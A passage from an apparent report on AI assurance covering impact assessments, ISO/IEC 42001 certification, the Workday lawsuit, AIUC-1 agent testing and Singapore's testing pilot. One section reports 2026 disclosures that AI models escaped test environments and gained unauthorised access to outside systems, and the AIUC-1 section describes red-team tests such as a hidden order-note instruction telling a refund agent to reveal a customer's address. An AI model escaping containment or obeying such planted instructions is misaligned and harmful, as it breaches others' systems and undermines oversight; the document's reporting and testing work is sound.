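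Blijden and colleagues caution that a poorly completed form can follow a good discussion, and every organisation told them that FRAIA had started a discussion about ethics. But outsiders cannot examine an unrecorded discussion. The consultants also found organisations very reluctant to share completed forms, whereas Canadian departments must publish their assessments. Their interview questions included whether a FRAIA had ever led an organisation to conclude that it could not use an algorithm, but their report does not give the answers.

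### The NHS design

Dutch groups often considered an algorithm's effects from the organisation's point of view rather than the citizen's. Blijden and colleagues found that organisations did not routinely include the views of affected people, and some did not know how to. *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' English edition of the first version, had suggested involving a citizen panel or interest group in early questions about the algorithm's purpose. The list of roles present at the 15 trials includes "citizen", among dozens of official and supplier roles.

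The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made participation a fixed step in the assessment process it designed with the NHS AI Lab, set out in *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022). The process was meant for companies and researchers seeking access to the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans and X-rays for training and testing AI.

The applicant would first write down the project's purpose and its possible benefits and harms. NHS staff would screen the application. The applicant's team would then present the project at a workshop, where patients and members of the public would discuss what could go wrong and for whom. The team would revise its assessment in response, and a data access committee would consider the revised version when deciding whether to release the data. The NHS would publish the assessment, and the team would update it as the project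 changed.

In this design, people outside the project take part in every assessment, whereas under FRAIA they take part only if an official thinks of inviting them. The committee also controls something the applicant needs, so the applicant has a reason to take objections seriously. A Dutch team only advises an official in its own organisation, who may be the person who wanted the algorithm.

But the workshop would take place before the applicant had the data, and often before a model existed. Patients could question the purpose or point out who was missing from the plan, but they could not examine error rates. The committee would also have no fixed threshold for acceptable risk.

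The government announced in February 2022 that the NHS would trial the design. The announcement does not establish that the trial went ahead, and the institute's report came out at the same time, so it could not include results. The design therefore shows how participation could work, but not whether it changes projects or decisions on access.

### What a discussion can add to a score

People in a discussion can raise risks that the writers of a scored questionnaire did not think of. A tenant in the overcrowding example might explain that residents will stop registering at their address once they hear about the algorithm. That would make the town's data less accurate and hurt residents, who may need registration to get services. The group could then change the plan, whereas the score from a questionnaire with no question about registration would not reflect this risk. People in a discussion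 can also object to the purpose itself, as welfare recipients in Amsterdam did with Smart Check.

These advantages depend on who takes part and whether others listen to them. Some organisations told Blijden and colleagues that people in their sessions quickly argued from their own position, and sometimes moved too fast to the algorithm's benefits. A single citizen among a dozen officials may find it hard to change that. Discussion also makes systems difficult to compare, because one group may call "medium" what another would call "serious". Scores are easier to compare, though Canadian departments can also disagree about the answers that produce them.

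FRAIA is harder to use for general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. Gerards and colleagues note that a government body usually cannot find out what data an outside supplier used to train the model or what biases the model has. A discussion group also cannot judge necessity without a clear purpose, so Gerards and colleagues advise the group to define specific uses first and then discuss how to prevent other uses.

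### What the law requires

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Blijden and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027.

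The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation must report the results to the national market surveillance authority. The EU's AI Office is responsible for a template, which did not yet exist when Gerards and colleagues wrote their guide. They added the required items to the second version of FRAIA and marked the corresponding questions.

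FRAIA goes further than this list. Article 27 does not require the organisation to show that the system is necessary or to compare it with alternatives, although other laws may. It also does not require the organisation to consult the people affected, and an introductory recital only suggests involving them where appropriate. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report for a Spanish coalition of civil society groups, calls for active participation in these assessments. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the duty to a checklist.

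Colorado took a similar approach in its 2024 AI law, which was written to cover private companies as well as public bodies. Under the original text, an organisation using AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. The organisation would have had to analyse the risk of discrimination, describe how it was reducing that risk, and list the measures it used to evaluate performance. In 2025 legislators moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves another session to revise the law, so the 2024 text may not match Colorado's current requirements.

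Neither Article 27 nor Colorado's original text sets an acceptable error rate, a maximum gap between groups or a level of risk at which an organisation must stop. Under either, an organisation could find that its system wrongly rejected one group twice as often as another, describe its planned response, and still have a complete assessment. Discrimination law might forbid it to use the system, but courts would have to decide that case by case.

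## Certifying an organisation's management of AI: ISO/IEC 42001 and its accredited auditors

An organisation that assesses its own AI can ask an outside certifier to confirm that it does so systematically. The main standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The certifier checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibility for its AI, assessed the risks, kept records and dealt with problems. It does not decide whether any AI system is accurate or fair enough, because the standard sets no minimum for either. The think tank CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and reports that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic all advertise certificates.

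### Requirements for managers, not for systems

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as older management standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Senior managers must adopt a policy on AI and give named people responsibility for it. The organisation must assess risks, train its staff, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, from a hospital that buys software for reading scans to a company that builds chatbots. No single error rate would suit all of them, so each organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable and what a system must achieve in testing.

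Suppose two companies sell software that scores CVs. Company A's policy is to hold back any version with an impact ratio below 0.8 for any group, and Company B sets the limit at 0.5. Both test every version, record the results and have a named manager approve each release, so both can earn a certificate. Company A then releases a version with a ratio of 0.75, and Company B releases one with a ratio of 0.55. Only Company A has broken its own rule, so the auditor would fault Company A, even though its software treats groups more equally. The auditor could ask Company B how it had taken discrimination law into account, but the standard sets no minimum impact ratio.

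CEPA similarly points out that the largest developers' certificates do not guarantee that ChatGPT will always answer accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also lacks the legal effect that EN 18286 has under the EU AI Act. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

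### The steps of a certification

The company first chooses the scope of its certificate. IBM's covers the management system behind its Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). Salesforce's covers three products: Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI. A company with ten AI products could certify its management of one and advertise the certificate on its home page, so a customer needs to read the scope before relying on the certificate.

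Suppose Company A puts its CV-scoring software in the scope and leaves out a chatbot it also sells. It then carries out two assessments. The risk assessment covers what could stop the company from meeting its aims for AI, such as a lawsuit or a data leak. The impact assessment covers what the software could do to people and society, such as giving low scores to applicants who took time off to raise children. The company has to grade these effects itself, as the Dutch discussion groups did.

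Next the company selects controls, the measures it will take to deal with the risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them under nine headings. They include recording where data came from, testing systems before release, logging events during use, telling users about incidents and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. The company compares its measures with the list and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives its reasons for using or leaving out each control. Before it can get a certificate, it must also audit itself and have its senior managers review the results.

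The certifier audits the company in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second. In the second, usually at least partly on site, the auditor interviews staff and checks a sample of records. At Company A, the auditor might choose three releases and ask for the test results, the name of the manager who approved each one and the response to any complaints. If nobody approved one of the releases, the auditor reports a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement.

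The certifier can issue a certificate only after the company has corrected any major nonconformity and the certifier has verified the correction. For a minor nonconformity, the company needs only a plan for correcting it that the certifier accepts. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final certification decision.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and carries out a fuller one before renewal. It can make a special visit after a serious complaint or a major change. It can also suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope.

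Openlayer, which sells software for AI compliance, gives a rough estimate of six to 12 months for certification and $5,000 to more than $30,000 for the first audit. A large developer would presumably pay more.

A certifier must confirm on request whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit report normally stays between the certifier and its client. Someone who reads only the certificate therefore cannot tell what limits the company set for itself, how often it broke them or how many nonconformities the auditor found. New York's bias audits are cruder, but anyone who finds one can check its arithmetic.

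### Who checks the certifier

The certificate is only as credible as the certifier, so an accreditation body checks the certifier, and other accreditation bodies check the accreditation body.

| Organisation | Examples | What it assesses | Standard that it must meet itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic, Workday | Its own AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Certifier | Schellman, BSI | The company's management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
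| Accreditation body | ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom | The certifier's competence and impartiality | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Other accreditation bodies | Foreign counterparts of ANAB and UKAS | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 and the terms of an international recognition arrangement |

The recognition arrangement, which the International Accreditation Forum ran for many years, is meant to let a company in one country rely on a certificate from an accredited certifier in another. Only the company seeking certification has to test the AI. The certifier examines records of those tests, the accreditation body examines how the certifier works, and accreditation bodies from other countries examine that body. If the company tested the wrong thing, the mistake could pass through every level even if everyone followed their procedures.

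Companies often describe their certification as "accreditation", although strictly only the certifier is accredited. Workday and Salesforce have both described their certificates this way, and OpenAI lists its own under the heading "Our accreditations".

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems of any kind. It requires them to be impartial, to use competent staff, to separate the audit from the certification decision, and to handle complaints and appeals. ISO/IEC 42006, a supplement for AI, followed in July 2025. ISO (2025) presents it as a way to make audits consistent and credible, since auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge.

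The January 2025 final draft of the supplement (ISO/IEC, 2025) has strict rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on their management of AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may teach general courses open to the public, and it may point out room for improvement during an audit if it does not recommend a specific solution. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, as New York employers choose and pay their bias auditors.

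The draft's rules on competence are looser. They list six areas of knowledge, including AI methods, AI law and the client's line of business, and specify which areas a certifier must cover when it reviews applications, conducts audits and decides on certificates. A team can pool its expertise, and the certifier defines how deep the knowledge must go. Two accredited certifiers could therefore send teams with quite different abilities to audit the same fraud-detection company, although the standard's descriptions of each area should narrow the difference.

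The certifier must also have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. The cover is for failings connected with the certification and is separate from product liability, so it is not meant for job applicants or patients harmed by a certified company's AI.

The length of an audit depends on how many people work on the client's AI, with adjustments for other factors. The published version (ISO/IEC, 2025) keeps audit time in a binding annex and includes example calculations and a certificate template.

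### Accreditation in the United States and the United Kingdom

US certifiers were issuing accredited certificates before the supplement was published. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, naming Schellman as the certifier and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) as Schellman's accreditor. At that point, ANAB could have judged Schellman's knowledge of AI only against the general standard and, at most, a draft of the supplement.

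The United Kingdom moved more slowly. In a pilot, its national accreditation body, UKAS, formed an advisory committee to define good certification of AI management and observed certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India. By September 2025, seven certifiers, including Schellman and BSI (the British Standards Institution), had nearly completed the process, and 12 more were applying. In January 2026, BSI became the first to receive UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, according to CEPA.

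Nobody appears to publish a reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Company announcements and voluntary registries identify only some holders. A count would also be of little use without each certificate's scope, since one certificate might cover a single product and another a whole company.

### Workday's certificate and the Mobley lawsuit

More than 11,000 organisations use Workday's software to manage staff and money, and many also recruit through it. On 12 June 2025 Workday (2025) announced that Schellman had certified its management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001. A second assessor, Coalfire, had attested that Workday's programme was in line with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

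Workday was already facing a federal lawsuit in California over the same kind of product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's system for recommending applicants discriminates by race, age and disability. On 16 May 2025, less than four weeks before the announcement, the court let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over who might join the age claim, as Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* explains. Lawyers call this step "conditional certification", which is unrelated to certification under a standard. The group may include millions of people, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

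McCann (2026) reported in *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature* that by mid-January 2026 the court had authorised notices to potential plaintiffs in the case against Workday. Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must face claims of discrimination based on age, race and other characteristics, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. Workday denies the claims.

For the certificate, Schellman examined how Workday manages AI, whereas the court will have to consider whether the software disadvantaged certain groups of applicants and, if so, whether the law allows that. Useful evidence would include each employer's selection rates by age and a comparison of how older and younger applicants with similar qualifications fared, neither of which appears in an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

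Workday's announcement claimed more than the certificate could support. It presented the two assessments as a step that "directly addresses any concerns" about how the company identifies and reduces risks to human rights and safety. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for finding discrimination, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether the procedure worked. Workday's later article, *Trust by Design*, is more careful: it cites the certificate as an independent evaluation of the company's framework for responsible AI, and points out that customers decide how to use the software.

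The lawsuit does not show that Schellman made a mistake, either. The claims are unproven, and Mobley sued before ISO and IEC published the standard, so his original complaint cannot concern decisions made under the management system that Schellman certified. Even if Workday loses, it may have deserved to pass the audit. A company can follow a sensible procedure, miss a problem and still meet the standard if it investigates and corrects the cause.

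### Anthropic, OpenAI and the escapes of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI reported its case in July (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). Anthropic reported three cases later that month (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026) and a fourth by September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). The first three dated back to April (Moyo, *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, 2026).

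Anthropic almost certainly held a certificate throughout the incidents. Schellman had issued it by January 2025, so its normal three-year term would run past them, and there is no sign that Schellman withdrew it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a voluntary registry, dates from October 2025 and was still online about a year later.

OpenAI probably held one too, though the public evidence is weaker. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge, and CEPA includes the company among the holders. StackPosture (2026), a website that tracks vendors' security credentials, recorded the certification on 10 June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed its incident. But the security page does not name the certifier or give a starting date. Two other company pages, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) and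 OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, list certificates for information security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001. Those pages mainly cover business services, which may explain the omission.

Neither company's public description makes clear whether its certificate covered the tests that went wrong. OpenAI describes a management system for its "consumer and business AI products and models", which could include models under test or only those that customers can use. Anthropic's announcement mentions no particular products, although the company makes the certificate available separately. One of the Claude models involved was an internal research model, and an outside partner, Irregular, took part in the exercises. An auditor who looked only at released products might not have examined those arrangements.

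Anthropic had described its certified system as including "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Its monitoring missed the April cases, which the company found in a later review of more than 141,000 test runs, begun after OpenAI's disclosure. This is evidence of a weakness in how Anthropic supervised its tests, and a certifier ought to ask about it at the next audit. It does not make the certificate false, because Schellman certified a way of managing risk and did not claim that any test environment was secure. Someone would have had to try to break out of an environment to establish that it was secure.

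### What management certificates are good for

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly reply that the certificate was never a guarantee against the problems in these cases. Certification does have the benefit of producing records. A company cannot pass the audit without written risk assessments, test results and decisions, and a regulator or court may later be able to demand them. In the Mobley case, for example, records of what Workday tested and when could help either side. Anthropic could look for past escapes because it had kept the data from its test runs, though a careful developer might have kept that data without a certificate.

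Another benefit of a management system is that it makes someone responsible. Without one, the data team and the lawyers may each assume that the other checked for discrimination. If an auditor asks who approved a release and gets no answer, they have found a problem without needing a definition of fairness.

A test result applies only to the version tested, and developers may change an AI system many times a year. A management auditor can check that the company retests after each change and acts on the results. The introduction to the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 explains that a product certification scheme can use a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid checking the same thing twice. The certifier could then spend more time testing the product.

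Customers seem to value the certificate even without such tests. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. Buyers may save time by accepting a certificate instead of sending every supplier a long questionnaire.

These arguments support the certificate as evidence of orderly management. They do not establish whether orderly management leads to fairer or safer AI, and there appears to be no published comparison of certified and uncertified companies that would. Such a comparison would be hard to make well, because companies that seek certificates may already be more careful than others. As a first step, certifiers could publish the nonconformities they find most often, without naming clients. The certificate would deserve less weight if auditors mostly found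 missing signatures and out-of-date documents than if they regularly found untested systems.

### Certifying auditors, their methods or their firms

ISO/IEC 42006 covers only certifiers of management systems. It does not cover people who measure bias, test models or review impact assessments, and in most places anyone can sell those services. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) addresses this wider market, which it values at just over £1 billion in 2024. The government found the quality of services unclear, partly because technical standards for both AI systems and their assessors were still in development. It considered three ways to improve quality:

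- certifying or registering the individuals who assess AI
- certifying the processes they use, such as a method for bias audits
- accrediting the firms they work for.

Certification of AI products was outside the roadmap's remit.

The government decided to start with credentials for individual professionals. It saw growing demand for them, including a call from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to register AI assurance professionals. It also had a recent model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which wrote a common standard of competence for cyber security professionals, who had lacked one. Qualifications could help customers choose an auditor and give newcomers a way into the field. Research for the government with the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms trained auditors themselves because the relevant courses were expensive and offered too little practical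 help.

Certifying processes was less attractive for the time being. The government pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost deterred many firms. AI assessors also often combine methods to suit each client, which makes it hard to certify a fixed process. A certified method is also harder to change when a better one appears.

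The government's most important objection was that certifying a process "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". In bias audits, for example, a system can do well on New York's measure and badly on Amsterdam's. If a certifier certified a process built on selection rates, customers might wrongly conclude that experts had agreed on that measure.

The roadmap's example of a possible process certificate has this problem. BSI sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, drawing on ISO/IEC 24027, a technical report that describes ways to measure bias but sets no requirements. The government suggests that certification against this report could one day build trust, but a certifier would first have to turn it into requirements that an audit process could meet or fail.

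There was a similar shortage of standards for accrediting assurance firms. The government thought it would be hard to write general requirements for all of them because their services vary so much. It suggested that accredited certification of the firms' own management systems might be the most feasible way to improve the firms in the near term. Customers could not tell from such certification whether a firm's bias tests were any good.

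Qualifying auditors first only partly avoids false consensus. An examination for AI auditors needs correct answers, so whoever writes it must decide what a competent bias audit looks like. But an examiner can ask candidates to calculate several measures of bias, explain them and say when each is misleading, without declaring one of them right. A professional body can also enforce rules on honesty and conflicts of interest, and expel members who break them, without any agreement about fairness. The government's decision to start with auditors is therefore sensible, provided that customers do not assume a qualified auditor is applying an agreed test.

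The government planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a description of the information auditors need from clients. It did not propose to create a regulated profession immediately because it thought that could be premature. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with AI auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

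The consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, in partnership with BCS, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS has experience of professional standards in computing, but it had also campaigned for registration and could gain members from it. By early December 2026 the consortium had apparently published neither the code of ethics nor the skills framework. The roadmap's timetable gives it until about June 2027 to publish them.

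## Testing the AI application itself: AIUC-1 and Singapore's assurance pilot

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company tests its AI, but the auditor does not run the tests. In two schemes that began in 2025, outsiders test the application itself, meaning a model and the instructions, data and software around it. AIUC-1 is a privately written set of requirements for AI agents, linked to a certificate and insurance. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms, partly to find out what a future standard should contain.

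### What AIUC-1 requires

An AI agent is software that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, such as finding an order and refunding it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with $15 million from investors, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The company takes advice from a consortium of more than 250 security leaders at large US companies, according to KPMG, which is joining the consortium. The Cloud Security Alliance lists itself, Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and the law firm Orrick among the technical contributors. None of the contributors it names represents the customers or workers who deal with agents.

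The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six categories. AIUC attached the text to its *Response to Consultation*, a filing with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

| Category | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
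| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, including bias and deception |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from taking unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

At least five of the 51 are optional, including those on flagging high-risk outputs for human review and on letting users stop the agent.

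Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers try to manipulate the agent, draw harmful or off-topic answers from it, and make it misuse its tools (the other software it can operate). They also check for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and for any further risks the company has listed. *AIUC-1 Explained*, an article by the security vendor Mindgard, reports more than 5,000 test scenarios. For weapons and cyberattacks, however, the main evidence is test results from the underlying model's developer.

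AIUC-1's tests for bias cover what an agent writes. The standard suggests benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, but does not require anyone to compare how often an agent selects people from different groups. A CV-sorting agent could apparently earn the certificate without anyone calculating an impact ratio, unless its maker listed unequal selection as a risk.

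### What happens when an agent fails a test

AIUC's filing outlines a test of an agent that handles refunds. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $100. The shop first shows the auditor how it set the limit and where it records the agent's actions. A tester then poses as a customer and argues for a $900 refund, or hides an instruction in an order note telling the agent to reveal someone else's address. If the agent complies, the shop might move the limit from the agent's written instructions to the payment system, where the agent cannot override it. The tester then repeats the test.

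AIUC-1 requires a record of the tests, the results and the repairs but, like ISO/IEC 42001, has no pass mark. AIUC says in the filing that the organisation using an agent, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The requirements also do not specify the number or severity of failures that would lead a company to lose its certificate.

Companies normally fix the weaknesses that testers find before they receive the certificate, according to *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, a page by Sensiba, one of the auditors. This makes agents safer, but the certificate looks the same whether an agent passed at once or after ten rounds of repairs. A retest can also overstate the agent's safety. If the company blocks the exact wording that fooled its agent and the tester repeats that wording, the agent will pass, though a slight variation might still fool it. AIUC updates its scenarios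 every quarter, which should help.

### Who may audit

AIUC accredits AIUC-1's auditors itself, whereas national accreditation bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. It had already certified Workday and Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The auditor reviews documents and technical evidence and reports to AIUC, which tests the agent and issues the certificate.

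Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's controls, help the client close them, and test the agent. Schellman then carries out the audit. AIUC therefore helps prepare the companies it certifies. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers of management systems from doing this, because people who have advised a client are badly placed to judge whether their advice worked. AIUC-1 has no comparable outside rule. Schellman stresses that it never advises the client, but the client still chooses the auditor.

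Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, but its own requirements still lack one.

### SOC 2 and the joint offering with the accountants

In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering for AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

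In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as privacy and confidentiality. A "Type II" report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the examiner might check when the company closed the accounts of a sample of former employees.

The two assessments can reveal different failures. For the shop's refund agent, a SOC 2 examination could reveal that a former employee can still log in and raise the $100 limit, while an AIUC-1 test could reveal that a customer can persuade the agent to exceed it. A buyer needs to know about both failures, and a single package saves the vendor from arranging two separate assessments. The AICPA also contributes professional rules for examiners, which AIUC could not supply on its own authority.

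Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" is too strong, because neither SOC 2 nor AIUC-1 sets an acceptable rate of wrong refunds, false answers or unfair rejections. "Independent" is also doubtful while AIUC advises clients and has an interest in selling them insurance. SOC 2 may soon cover more AI risks, since KPMG expects the AICPA's forthcoming changes to the criteria to address AI.

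### What a buyer can see

KPMG has a certified agent and names Fin (customer service), Harvey (legal work), Cursor (programming) and Lovable (app building) as other certificate holders. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that Schellman had audited its agents.

None of these companies appears to have published its test results. Cursor offers its certificates and reports on request, according to a security policy change recorded in August by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such policies. A business considering Cursor can therefore ask for more than a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would normally provide. But outsiders cannot compare Harvey's failure rate with a competitor's, and a shopper who deals with a certified agent has no practical way to check anything.

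AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, quoted in Harvey's announcement, contrasts the technical testing with "a paper review". That contrast fits the quarterly tests but not the whole certificate. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements, and advises buyers to look at the testing behind them. He also recommends asking which model versions and tools the audit covered and requesting the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

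### Whether insurance makes the certificate reliable

AIUC answers doubts about its certificate mainly by pointing out that it also sells insurance. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". On this argument, insurers will demand good tests because they lose money when agents fail, and certificates will therefore track risk. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview with Orrick, the law firm that contributed to AIUC-1, he appeals to the history of standards, which does offer a precedent. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory now called UL, whose safety tests for electrical goods became widely used standards.

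However, insurers lose money only on the failures they cover. AIUC's first policy, for the voice-software company ElevenLabs, covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). An insurer with that policy has little reason to care whether an agent treats groups of people unequally. Even a covered failure costs the insurer nothing if the person harmed never finds out, as often happens when software rejects job applicants.

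AIUC's incentive to certify strictly also depends on how much of each claim it pays. Its founders argue, in Zeltser's summary, that losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC, but TBPN Digest reported that traditional insurers back the policies. If those insurers paid 95% of a $1 million claim, they would lose $950,000, while AIUC would lose $50,000 and some of its reputation. AIUC would still have a reason to be strict, but a much weaker one than the insurers have.

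An insurer can raise the price, cap the payout or exclude the risk instead of demanding better tests. Guests from AIUC said on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded that many insurers were beginning to exclude AI risks from their cyber policies. An insurer that has excluded a risk no longer gains from testing for it. Exclusions may create demand for AIUC's own policies, but those policies will have limits too.

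Even a strict insurer needs to know which tests predict claims, and it has few claims to learn from. If 200 insured agents go a year without a claim, the true claim rate could still be as high as about 1.5% a year, at 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by 200). If certification halved the rate from 2% to 1%, the insurer would need about 2,300 certified agents and 2,300 uncertified ones, each insured for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. By then many of the agents would be running on different models. AIUC's guests on the podcast also said that past losses become a poor guide as models change.

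AIUC simulates failures instead of waiting for them. This produces plenty of data quickly, but nobody has yet shown that agents with more test failures cause larger losses. Early electrical insurers had an easier task because fires were common and faulty wires behaved in much the same way.

Insurers also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once. Many agents run on the same few models, so one faulty update could cause losses at hundreds of insured companies in the same week. A test of a single agent cannot measure that risk. In its filing, AIUC recommends that financial institutions and regulators monitor how many organisations depend on the same model or platform.

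Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. If AIUC refuses a certificate, it could lose an insurance sale as well as a client.

AIUC can reply that a company that sees test results and insurance claims together can improve its tests faster than a committee could, and that insurers would leave if its certificates proved worthless. This is plausible, but outsiders could check it only if AIUC or its insurers published claims data alongside test results. In its filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on only a few assessors or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". For now, the insurance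 is useful mainly because it may pay a customer after a failure, and it provides little evidence of how likely a failure is.

### Singapore's pilot

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places, in ten industries. By late May it had published a main report and 17 case studies.

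AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the main report, lists five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be live or due to go live, which excluded prototypes.
- The work had to be technical testing, not a check of whether the organisation followed procedures.
- The tester had to examine the whole application and not just the model underneath.
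- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

The fourth rule reflects the pilot's main idea, that a good model can still make a poor application. In a hospital, for example, the software connecting a model to patient records might retrieve the wrong patient's file, and even an accurate summary of that file would be dangerous. The AI Verify Foundation notes that organisations also tolerate fewer errors in a clinical tool than in a customer-service chatbot.

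The pilot did not impose a common set of tests, so each pair had to decide which risks mattered in its setting, and this was one of the hardest parts. According to TechNode Global, IMDA found that risks often depended on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, and recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. At the hospital, for example, a general worry about accuracy is too vague to test, but a doctor could turn it into something a tester can count, such as how often a summary leaves out an allergy.

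Testers then need to grade the answers. They often use a second model, which makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but that model also makes mistakes. Suppose 2% of an application's answers are wrong, and the second model flags 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones. The measured error rate will be 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. An application with twice as many errors will have a measured rate of 8%, so it will look only slightly worse.

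Human experts can correct for this by grading a sample themselves to estimate *h*, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and *f*, the share of right answers that it flags. The true error rate is then (reported rate − *f*)/(*h* − *f*). In the example, (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) gives the correct 2%. Both *h* and *f* can differ between, say, legal and medical answers.

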